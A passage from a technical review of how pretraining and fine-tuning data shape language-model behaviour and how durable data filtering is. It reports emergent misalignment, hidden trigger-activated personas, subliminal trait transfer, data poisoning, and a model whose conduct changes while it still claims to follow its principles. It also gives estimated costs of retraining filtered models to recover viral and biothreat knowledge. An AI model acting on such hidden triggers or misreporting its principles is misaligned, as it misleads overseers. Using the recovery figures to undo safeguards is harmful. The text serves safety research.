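| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Adding toxic training data made the uncorrected model worse but improved every corrected model, though only slightly when the correction was fine-tuning on example answers. Weakly steering the model trained with toxic data worked better than strongly steering the model trained without it, and did less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The benefit of steering peaked when around 10 percent of the data was toxic.

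Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model represents more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with, say, informal speech, pushing the activity 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from informal speech. With an overlap of 0.3, the side effect is only 3 units, so the developer can push harder before the writing suffers.

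In a toy model with 12 patterns and 4 dimensions, Li and colleagues found that a rare pattern became less entangled as they added more examples of it. In language models, they used a less direct measure: how accurately a simple classifier could detect toxicity from the internal activity. Adding toxic data raised accuracy by only about one point on average. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that it explains the whole effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself.

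Tice and colleagues found a similar pattern. Models trained throughout on examples of AI systems behaving badly made misaligned choices 27 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 35 percent for models given no added examples. When the same kind of text was added late, the rate was about 45 percent. Bad examples may help only if they come early in training and a correction follows.

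Removing all harmful text from the training data is therefore a poor way to shape a model's behaviour. Without toxic text, a model may be harder to correct, and without harmful requests, it may not learn to refuse them. The evidence for the second point is weaker than it looks, because the two studies that found it share authors and data. But these findings don't justify leaving weapons instructions in the data. Such instructions can give an attacker new abilities, unlike insults on 4chan, and Rathi and Radford found that removing medical knowledge made refusal easier to teach. Toxic data are also risky in an open-weight model, because users can turn off the steering and keep a model that is more toxic than one trained on clean data.

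### Post-training that points the other way

Further training on mathematics problems and Python code tests only whether good conduct survives training on largely unrelated data. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested whether good conduct survives training that contradicts it, using models of up to 110 billion parameters.

Baines and colleagues invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading runs. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 example decisions in which both principles led to the same choice. The charter documents led the largest model trained on them to follow the charter in 90 percent of later cases where the two principles conflicted.

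Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with decisions that favoured the cheapest crew reduced the rate at which the model followed the charter to 13 percent, even though it had read 190 million tokens about the charter. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

The charter also had a limited effect on rules that the example decisions never demonstrated. Training on text about it raised compliance with two such rules from 19 to 53 percent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller one. This is a serious weakness, because developers teach general principles mainly to cover situations they can't demonstrate.

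The experiment used a simple fictional task and mostly one training run per condition, and companies may have better methods. Baines and colleagues cite conflicting results from the companies. Anthropic researchers found that training on documents about the principles for its Claude models improved behaviour in new tasks, and that the effect could survive reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers found that such effects tended to disappear when they trained a model to reason.

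### Ignorance and good conduct

Training a model to behave well makes dangerous answers less likely in contexts that resemble its training, but the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights, and some other context may bring it out. If the model lacks that knowledge, dangerous answers are less likely in every context that doesn't supply it.

| Situation | Ignorant model | Well-disposed model |
|---|---|---|
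| A user disguises a harmful request | Has little to reveal | May comply |
| A user supplies the missing knowledge | May help | May still refuse |
| Someone retrains the weights to cause harm | Has to learn the subject | May need only a change of habit |
| A qualified researcher asks for help | Can't help | Can help |
| An agent could deceive its user to finish a task | Can still deceive | May be honest, if the lesson carries over |

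The difference in durability can be large. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of training on biological threats, while 164 contrary examples were enough to reverse the charter model's choices. The experiments measured different things, so the ratio between the two figures means little. But changing which of two known principles a model follows is easier than teaching it a science.

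Developers can both filter training data and add to it, since the two methods fail in different situations. Filtering may add little if the aim is only to shape a model's behaviour. Tice and colleagues found that removing discussion of AI, in addition to adding good examples, lowered the misaligned rate from 9 to 4 percent before post-training, but this advantage disappeared after post-training. They still see a case for filtering some technical material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when somebody is watching it. A developer could remove those accounts and the most dangerous biology material, but keep stories about deceitful machines.

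## Predicting what a dataset will teach

Developers who filter or add training data rely on a prediction of how the data will affect the model. The prediction is sometimes wrong, as it was for the Anthropic researchers whose best-scoring classifier made a useless filter. Reading the data more carefully helps only up to a point, because a dataset doesn't fully determine the model that training produces.

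### Many models fit the same data

Suppose a training program has found a function f that gives the right output for every example. If g is any function that equals zero on all the examples, f + g fits them just as well. With examples at x = 1, 2 and 3, one such g is c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). At x = 4 it equals 6c, which can be any number, so the examples alone don't determine the output there.

Researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Suppose recorded cases grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 and a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 both fit the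 records. But the first pair implies that about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak, and the second only about 4.5 percent. Because both pairs fit the early records, the forecast depends on where the fitting program happened to start.

Large neural networks have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on distorted ones. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease performed similarly on photographs from the types of camera in their training data,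 but diverged on a type that wasn't in that data. Among 100 versions of a language model that rated the similarity of two sentences, some relied on gender stereotypes about jobs far more than others.

Nobody could have predicted these differences by reading the data, because every copy was trained on the same data. The copies did agree closely on inputs like those in training, since training programs strongly favour some functions over others. The uncertainty is mostly about unfamiliar inputs. A developer can measure it by training several copies, but can hardly afford to do so for a leading model.

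### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

Drexler accepted that a system could extend its knowledge by inference, within limits. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, explored those limits by giving models the evidence for a fact but not the fact. They gave five large cities code names, such as City 50337 for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from another place. These places were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the city, so no single statement revealed much about which city it was. Afterwards, with none of the statements in its context, the model did consistently better than a baseline at naming the city, its country and its typical food.

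This is consistent with the rule that a model can't output information that isn't in its data. Exact distances from three known cities are usually enough to locate a point, and GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is. Together, the statements therefore contained the answer, but a filter for documents naming the answer would have removed none of them.

The models also estimated how biased a coin was from separate records of single flips, and wrote the definition of a function from separate pairs of inputs and outputs. But the ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the 19 functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. Both models are several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about what a current model would miss.

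A laboratory procedure should be harder to infer than a city, because it has many steps and the data may contain no evidence for some of them. Drexler's limits seem to exist, but they probably widen as models improve, and a developer can't find them just by searching the data for the forbidden fact.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Models can also generalise from examples in ways their developers don't expect. In 2025 a team led by Jan Betley fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code that the user didn't ask for and isn't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This is called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and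 Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley's team had selected afterwards, but 6 percent on 48 questions registered in advance.

Two control datasets show how hard this would have been to foresee. Training on secure code didn't have the effect. Training on the same insecure code didn't have it either, on the original tests, when the users had requested the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The assistant's answers in that control were the same as in the original insecure-code dataset, so a developer who checked only the answers would have had no reason to treat the two differently. Betley's team suggested that a flaw implies a malicious assistant only when the user didn't request it. On this view, fine-tuning changes the model's persona, a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description could capture.

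The effect extends beyond bad behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a model that learned to give 19th-century names for birds and then behaved in general as if it were the 19th century.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, training each open model with two random seeds. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, did so with both seeds. Three others, including the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, became misaligned with only one seed. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found a decline in all four models it tested. This is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's results, because the two models whose sizes are public both have more than 200 billion parameters. A developer who tested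 the insecure-code dataset on a small model would probably have concluded that it was harmless.

Stopping training early often helped. In five of the seven runs in which an open model became misaligned, a version saved earlier in training had learned at least 90 percent of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. Stopping early didn't work for training on reckless medical advice, which made all 12 models tested misaligned well before they had learned that much of the task.

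### Inoculation prompting

Another remedy is inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to the bad training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. The usual explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, so training does less to change how the model behaves without it. Schreiber and Goldstein report that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 percent to about 3 percent. Anthropic has used the technique in training its production models, according to Dubiński and colleagues.

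However, the model still learns the behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) easily brought it back with an instruction to be evil, and to some degree with one that merely mentioned insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found less obvious triggers, using a dataset whose answers matched details of Hitler's life. A model fine-tuned on it without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the dataset's special format. With inoculation, seven of ten models did this at most 1 percent of the time. But the inoculation instruction, which asked for unexpected characters in role play, raised the rate to nearly 100 percent, and even an instruction never to adopt such characters brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

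Diluting the bad data can hide the problem in much the same way. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When they asked for the answers as Python code, the rate was 25 percent, and it was still 22 percent when only a fifth of the mixture was insecure code. Further training on 10,000 helpful conversations worked better. It cut the rate with the Python format to 0.41 percent, though that was still about ten times the rate without the format.

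Inoculation is still worth using when a developer can't remove the bad examples, because most users will never supply the trigger. But it doesn't make the data safe, so a developer who uses it should test the model with instructions that resemble the inoculation, including ones that mean the opposite.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

In another 2025 experiment, led by Alex Cloud, the training data were lists of numbers, which look less worrying than insecure code. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything else and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before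 fine-tuning. This effect is called subliminal learning, and it can also transmit misaligned behaviour.

Cloud's team found the effect when the teacher and student started as the same model, but not when they started from independent random weights. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why. Let both models start with weights w₀, and let training move the teacher to w₀ + t. For small changes, the teacher's outputs on any set of inputs change by about Jt, where the matrix J records how sensitive those outputs are to each weight. If the student takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the loss, its weights change by

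s = η JᵀJt, so that s · t = η |Jt|² ≥ 0,

where η is the step size. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about, and it moves partly in the teacher's direction whenever their outputs differ at all. The weights that hold the trait can move with the others. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the argument no longer applies.

The theorem covers one small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee the same direction over a whole training run, once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. It also doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire any particular trait to a noticeable degree.

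A shared start is very helpful but not necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared students by whether each chose the teacher's animal more often than every student in a control group did.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
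| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

These models had only 160 million parameters. Tang and colleagues also generated sequences that matched how often the teacher used each number but were otherwise random. These sequences still produced 40 to 92 percent of the effect, so number frequencies explain much of it. The information was spread across thousands of lists, and reading any one of them would not have revealed it.

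It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of a small adapter, although Tang and colleagues did find it with full fine-tuning. The effect also depends heavily on context. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when it had the same standing instruction as in training, but in only 13 percent when it had none. Still, developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, including the rewritten documents and examples of good conduct described above. Filtering that text for mentions of the trait isn't enough, so developers should also record which model wrote each document and be especially careful when that model shares an origin with the one being trained.

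### Rare documents and inspection by sampling

Somebody may also put harmful documents into a dataset on purpose, which is called data poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that roughly the same small number of malicious documents affected models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. This suggests that an attacker doesn't need to control a fixed share of the data, so larger datasets may not be safer. The planted behaviour was crude, and the result may not hold for subtler behaviour or much larger models.

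This is bad news for developers who check a dataset by reading a random sample. If k of the N documents are malicious, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is about

1 − e^(−kn/N).

Suppose 200 of the 400 million documents in a dataset are malicious. A random sample of a million documents has a 39 percent chance of including at least one of them, and the developer would need to sample about six million for a 95 percent chance. If the dataset were ten times larger but still contained only 200 malicious documents, the sample would also have to be ten times larger to give the same chance. A reviewer must then recognise the document as malicious, which may be difficult when reading it on its own.

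Sampling is a good way to learn what is common in a dataset, such as its languages or typical quality. To deal with rare material, developers need to check every document automatically and record where each one came from, so that they can restrict or exclude sources that strangers can edit. They can't rely on ordinary tests to catch what gets through, because planted behaviour may appear only in response to a particular cue.

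### Influence estimates and small trials

Influence functions estimate how a model would have turned out without a particular training document. The direct way to find out is to retrain without it, which is impossibly expensive for millions of documents. The estimate uses calculus instead. If a model has trained on n documents, removing document z changes its loss on some test text q by approximately

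(1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where each ∇L is a gradient and the matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. If learning from z pushed the weights in a direction that also helps with q, removing z makes the model worse at q.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum, which rarely happens in large models. *Under the Influence* (2026) explains that the usual mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates, which may no longer be the effect of removing the document. Repetition is also a difficulty, because when a hundred documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing.

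Influence estimates have had some success in tracing false facts to training examples. In *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers planted errors in the training data, such as the claim that the Italian cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. Removing the ten examples ranked most influential for each subject and retraining made the model repeat the errors less often. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data. The estimates also require a trained model, so they are better suited to finding the cause of a fault than to forecasting one.

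Before a large pretraining run, developers usually compare datasets by training small models on them. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports on more than 20,000 training runs. At standard learning rates, the small models' ranking of datasets correlated at less than 0.75 with the large models' ranking. Training the small models at much lower learning rates improved the agreement. Small models may also score at chance on a hard test whatever their data, so the choice of measure matters too. *DataDecide* (2025) found that for most small models, the probability given to the correct answer was at least as good a guide as any other measure.

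Small trials are useful for choosing data that improve general ability, but they are much less reliable for predicting safety problems, because some, such as emergent misalignment from insecure code, may appear only in large models.

### Measuring how data shift a persona

A developer can also measure in which direction a dataset is likely to push a model's persona. Researchers prompt the model to show a trait, such as flattery, and then to avoid it. The average difference in its internal activity between the two is called a persona vector,

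v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it).

They can then run the model on the answers in a proposed dataset and on its own answers to the same questions. If activity on the dataset's answers lies further along v than activity on the model's own answers, training on the dataset will probably strengthen the trait. This check requires no training, and it can reveal a tendency too slight to notice in any single answer.

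Researchers have also used these vectors to try to stop models from learning a trait, by adding v to the model's activity during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. As with inoculation prompting, supplying the trait from outside is meant to reduce how much the weights learn it. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that the method only partly suppressed the traits it targeted. Without the method, training on examples of a trait raised the rate at which models showed it from 4–34 percent to 89–100 percent.

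Related methods give useful but rough forecasts. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports a test in which a model's unintended preference for pandas reached 63 percent after fine-tuning. The forecast made before training was 23 percent, while searches of the data for keywords or related meanings predicted no risk.

Capable language models are surprisingly bad at reading a dataset and predicting what training on it will do. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with over 5,000 questions about whether a given dataset would make a given model noticeably worse in some respect, such as deception. A forecaster's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a case that went wrong than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A structured method scored 0.80. It had one model search the dataset for signs of corruption,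 then combined the findings with how often each problem had arisen in earlier training runs and how prone the new model already was to it. Even so, this method would misjudge many datasets. When Chen and colleagues used these signals to clean a real dataset, models trained on the cleaned data usually did better on multiple-choice tests but showed no clear benefit in open conversation.

### Forecasting side effects before and after training

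Suppose the hospital company wants to fine-tune its summariser to be more cooperative with doctors' requests. By reading the examples, it can predict fairly well what they will teach directly, but side effects are harder to foresee. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models to show each of 24 traits separately and measured how the other traits changed. Training for cooperation made the models more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests. The table shows how well different forecasts ranked the side effects, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

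| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | About 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in human personality | 0.32 |

Experiments on other models were the best guide to what a dataset would teach. The second best method was to instruct the model to be cooperative and observe what else changed, which needed few resources. Expert-sounding reasoning about the data was much less accurate than either.

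Forecasts improve again once some training has taken place. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they did so on others. They found a regular relationship,

Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained),

where each p is a rate of unsafe answers and Φ⁻¹ converts it to a position on the bell curve. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, for instance, a model that is unsafe 50 percent of the time on the trained subject would be unsafe 31 percent of the time on the other, and a rise to 84 percent on the first would mean a rise to 62 percent on the second. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out and predicted its results from the rest, the line typically explained about two thirds of the variation for unsafe advice and 94 percent for flattery. The developer has to measure the trained behaviour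 first, though. The slope for unsafe advice was also lower when only the last few layers of the model could change, which nobody could have learned from the data.

Nearly all this work on forecasting behaviour concerns fine-tuning, where the company can instead simply train several copies with different seeds and test them. Forecasts would be most valuable before pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, but they are least developed there. A careful developer can expect a model to lack knowledge that the data neither state nor imply, to handle inputs like those in training about as well as earlier models did, and to pick up any habit that most of the examples share. The developer can find out only after training which of the many possible models a run has produced, and how that model behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

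A developer has to know which prompts to test. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were harmful, and all the harmful ones were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. A tester who had read the recipes would have known to include prompts about fish.

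## Checking that removed knowledge stays removed

Filtering a subject out of the training data doesn't guarantee that the model lacks knowledge of it, because filters miss documents and models can infer some of what is missing. Even if the knowledge is absent at release, somebody may teach the model the subject later. Durability is how much effort that teaching takes. To measure it, a developer can test the model with questions, give it the missing material in its context, retrain it by a measured amount, and then compare the effort of that retraining with the effort of learning the subject from scratch.

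### Questioning the model

Direct questions are easy to ask and can quickly show that a filter has failed, but a test score can reflect things other than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered biothreat material out of the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, found that always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46 percent, almost as high as their unfiltered model. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder test of 1,076 questions that scores each possible answer separately, so the model can't compare the options. The filtered models scored at chance on this test, which is better evidence that they lack the knowledge than a low multiple-choice score.

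O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about biothreats, hoping to keep the filtered knowledge out for longer. The models' test scores often went up. False documents shouldn't teach correct facts, so they suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the test questions.

A model can also contain information that its answers don't reveal. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examined Evo 2, an open-weight model that reads DNA. Its developers had left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. Evo 2's outputs predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses poorly. But a simple statistical readout of its internal activity, which required no change to the weights, predicted them about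 as well as a model trained without such a filter. The readout was trained on 5,600 measured mutations, so some of the knowledge may have come from those measurements instead of from Evo 2.

### Supplying the missing material

The next check is an open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and tested their models with and without the abstract in the context. The filtered models had lost the facts, but they did well when they could read the abstract.

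This limits the usefulness of Drexler's claim that information absent from a system's inputs is absent from its outputs. The inputs include the context, which filtering the training data doesn't affect, and a search tool can add any page it can reach to that context. The claim is still true, but filtering protects people only if someone also controls what the system reads while in use.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the page without the model. This is a good reply when the danger lies in a single fact, but a weaker one when a task requires finding, understanding and combining thirty papers, which is the sort of work people use agents for. The open-book test doesn't measure how well a filtered model would do this, because each question needed only one abstract, which contained the answer. Gaps in the model's background knowledge might make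 a specialised paper hard for it to use, unless it can look up the background too.

Adding circuit breaking, another safeguard, can partly address this weakness. This post-training method scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a chosen subject. Models with this safeguard resisted answering the biothreat questions even when given the abstract. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

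### Retraining by a measured amount

To measure how well the removal withstands retraining, testers fine-tune the filtered model on the removed subject and score it at regular intervals. The model has recovered the knowledge when its score matches that of an unfiltered model of the same size and training. If it falls short at one checkpoint and matches at the next, the amount of fine-tuning needed for recovery lies between the two.

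The unfiltered twin is essential for comparison. Wei and colleagues used 28.9 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip, to raise Evo 2's average correlation with measured mutation effects from 0.034 to 0.164. The improvement was clear, but nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2, so they could compare the result only with different kinds of model.

If retraining restores the removed knowledge, testers have an upper limit on the effort needed to recover it, since a better method might take less. If retraining fails, they know only that this particular attack was too weak.

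### Filtering viruses out of protein models

In October 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study that included the necessary twin models. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 50 million protein sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The models learn by predicting hidden letters from the rest of the string.

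The filters were nested, so each one removed everything that the next narrower one did.

| Filter | Proteins removed | Share of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Widest | All viral proteins and close relatives from other organisms | 4.8% |
| All viruses | All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| Eukaryote viruses | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| Human viruses | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |

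Maiwald and colleagues tested the models in several ways. One was the average loss on proteins held out of training. Another used the model to predict which mutations damage a protein, by comparing the probabilities it gives to the original and the mutant letter:

score = log p(mutant | rest of protein) − log p(original | rest of protein).

They then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and laboratory measurements.

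In the 3-billion-parameter model, filtering out all viruses lowered the average rank correlation on 31 sets of viral measurements by 0.124. The loss on viral proteins rose by 0.173, so the model gave the correct amino acid about 16 percent less probability on average. The filter had little effect on other proteins, where the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size.

The fall varied widely between viruses, though. The retrovirus family accounted for only six of the 31 sets of measurements but more than half of the total fall. On nine sets from the influenza family, the correlation fell by just 0.018. Filtering reduced performance most where the unfiltered model had done well, and these models were relatively poor at viruses in general. A developer worried about influenza could wrongly conclude from the average that the filter had worked for that virus.

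Wider filters damaged viral predictions more, but with diminishing returns. In the 650-million-parameter models, removing 42 times as many sequences increased the damage only 1.6 times.

To measure recovery, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed from the training data. For the largest model, recovery took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), or 12 to 20 hours on one H100, which costs $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The retrained model also responded to further training almost exactly as its unfiltered counterpart did. It became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but that would matter little to an attacker interested in viruses.

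### Why the effect and the cost grew with size

The effects below are for the filter that removed all viruses. The recovery figures are for the widest filter, on the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover.

| Parameters | Added loss on viral proteins | Fall in rank correlation | ExaFLOPs to recover | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | None | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
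| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.002 | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.019 | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.068 | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.124 | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The falls in rank correlation are statistically clear only for the two largest models, and Maiwald and colleagues trained each model just once. Still, the trend is consistent and easy to explain. A larger model can learn more from the same data, but the filter had removed the viral proteins. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered models gained 0.196 in rank correlation on viral mutations, while the filtered ones gained 0.071. On other proteins, both gained about 0.23. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral mutations also widened during training, so the filter would probably cause a larger loss in a model trained for longer.

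The cost of recovery is roughly

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of retraining. N raises the cost directly, because every token requires more arithmetic in a larger model. D depends on two opposing effects. Maiwald and colleagues initially expected larger models to need fewer tokens, and these models did learn faster from each step of retraining. But they also had more ground to make up, and this outweighed their faster learning.

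The increase in D is clearer at the smaller sizes. The costs imply that D is about 0.3 to 0.4 billion tokens for the 150-million-parameter model, 0.9 to 1.0 billion for the 650-million one and 0.8 to 1.3 billion for the largest, so the last increase in cost could come entirely from the model's size. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost might become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But if D stayed near a billion tokens, retraining a model a hundred times larger would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, which a small organisation could still afford.

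Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in language models, where larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training. The protein models all trained on the same number of tokens whatever their size, which may explain part of the difference. A developer shouldn't rely on either trend until somebody repeats the comparison on much larger models.

### Comparing the cost with learning from scratch

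A price in dollars doesn't show whether a filter removed knowledge or merely hid it. For that, the useful figure is

R = (tokens needed to restore the knowledge) / (tokens needed to learn it in the first place).

If R is close to 0, the knowledge was probably still in the weights and retraining only uncovered it, as often happens after unlearning. If R is close to 1, the model had to learn the subject again.

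The number of tokens needed to recover removed knowledge should be compared with the number of training tokens about the removed subject, because comparing it with the whole training set makes the filter look weak. The largest protein model trained on about 315 billion tokens, and viral proteins made up only 0.88 percent of the sequences. If they were of typical length, the unfiltered model trained on roughly 2.8 billion tokens of them. Recovery took between a quarter and a half of that number, which is less than half a percent of the total. The filtered model apparently had to relearn much of the subject. It needed relatively few tokens to do so because the subject was small and the model had already learned a great deal about proteins in general.

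Filtering can thus do what its advocates claim and still be easy to reverse. When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the language-model study, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." That fairly describes the attacks in the study but is too strong as a general statement. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the language-model filter would cost less than $100, based on about ten hours on a newer chip.

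That estimate may be somewhat low because it assumes that the longest attack in the language-model study, about 300 million tokens, is enough to restore the lost knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their filtered models still resisted the attack at that point. But even ten times as much computing would cost only about $500.

The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable text, which may be the larger expense. WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, even though these cover relatively harmless material. O'Brien and colleagues infer that good training data could require tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. For proteins, most of the relevant data are public. The same filtering method may therefore protect a language model considerably more than a protein model, even if the computing costs are similar.

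Attackers also need skill, though this obstacle is probably shrinking. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how language models can help people remove the safeguards from open-weight biological models. It concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them when the data are public.

### Unsafe images without unsafe training data

Some capabilities survive even when the developer removes every example that a filter can find. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on up to 8 million images, varying the share that a classifier had marked as unsafe, for instance for violence or nudity. They then requested 10,000 images from each version, 9,000 of them with prompts designed to elicit unsafe images.

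| Training images | Unsafe outputs | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 1.2% unsafe, as collected | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| None marked unsafe | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| None marked unsafe by any of four classifiers | 13.6% | Not tested |
| Real photographs, none marked unsafe | 23.1% | Not tested |

The other training sets consisted of synthetic images. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, about 1 percent of the images from every model were unsafe, so a tester who used only these prompts would have seen no difference between the models trained on the cleanest and dirtiest sets.

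Images that the filter missed can explain only part of the remaining 16.6 percent. A majority of the other three classifiers flagged just 1.0 percent of the supposedly clean images. In the same experiment, a 1.2 percent share of unsafe images added 4 points, so the missed images matter but are far from enough to explain the rest. Friedrich and colleagues think that the generator mostly combines safe elements into unsafe pictures. For example, a model that has learned to draw people, knives and red liquid can draw a stabbing without having seen a photograph of one.

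The image generator also relied on a text encoder, a separate network that converts the prompt into numbers and had been trained earlier on its own data. Replacing it with an encoder trained to discard unsafe meanings cut the rate from 16.6 to 9.6 percent. A separately trained component can therefore bring information into a system that the developer never put into the main training set.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well against precise facts found in few documents, and badly against tendencies a model can learn from almost anything. The image results partly fit this. Nudity and sexual content, which depend on knowing what particular things look like, rose steadily with the share of unsafe training images. Hateful and self-harm images showed no such trend.

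### Retraining with harmless data

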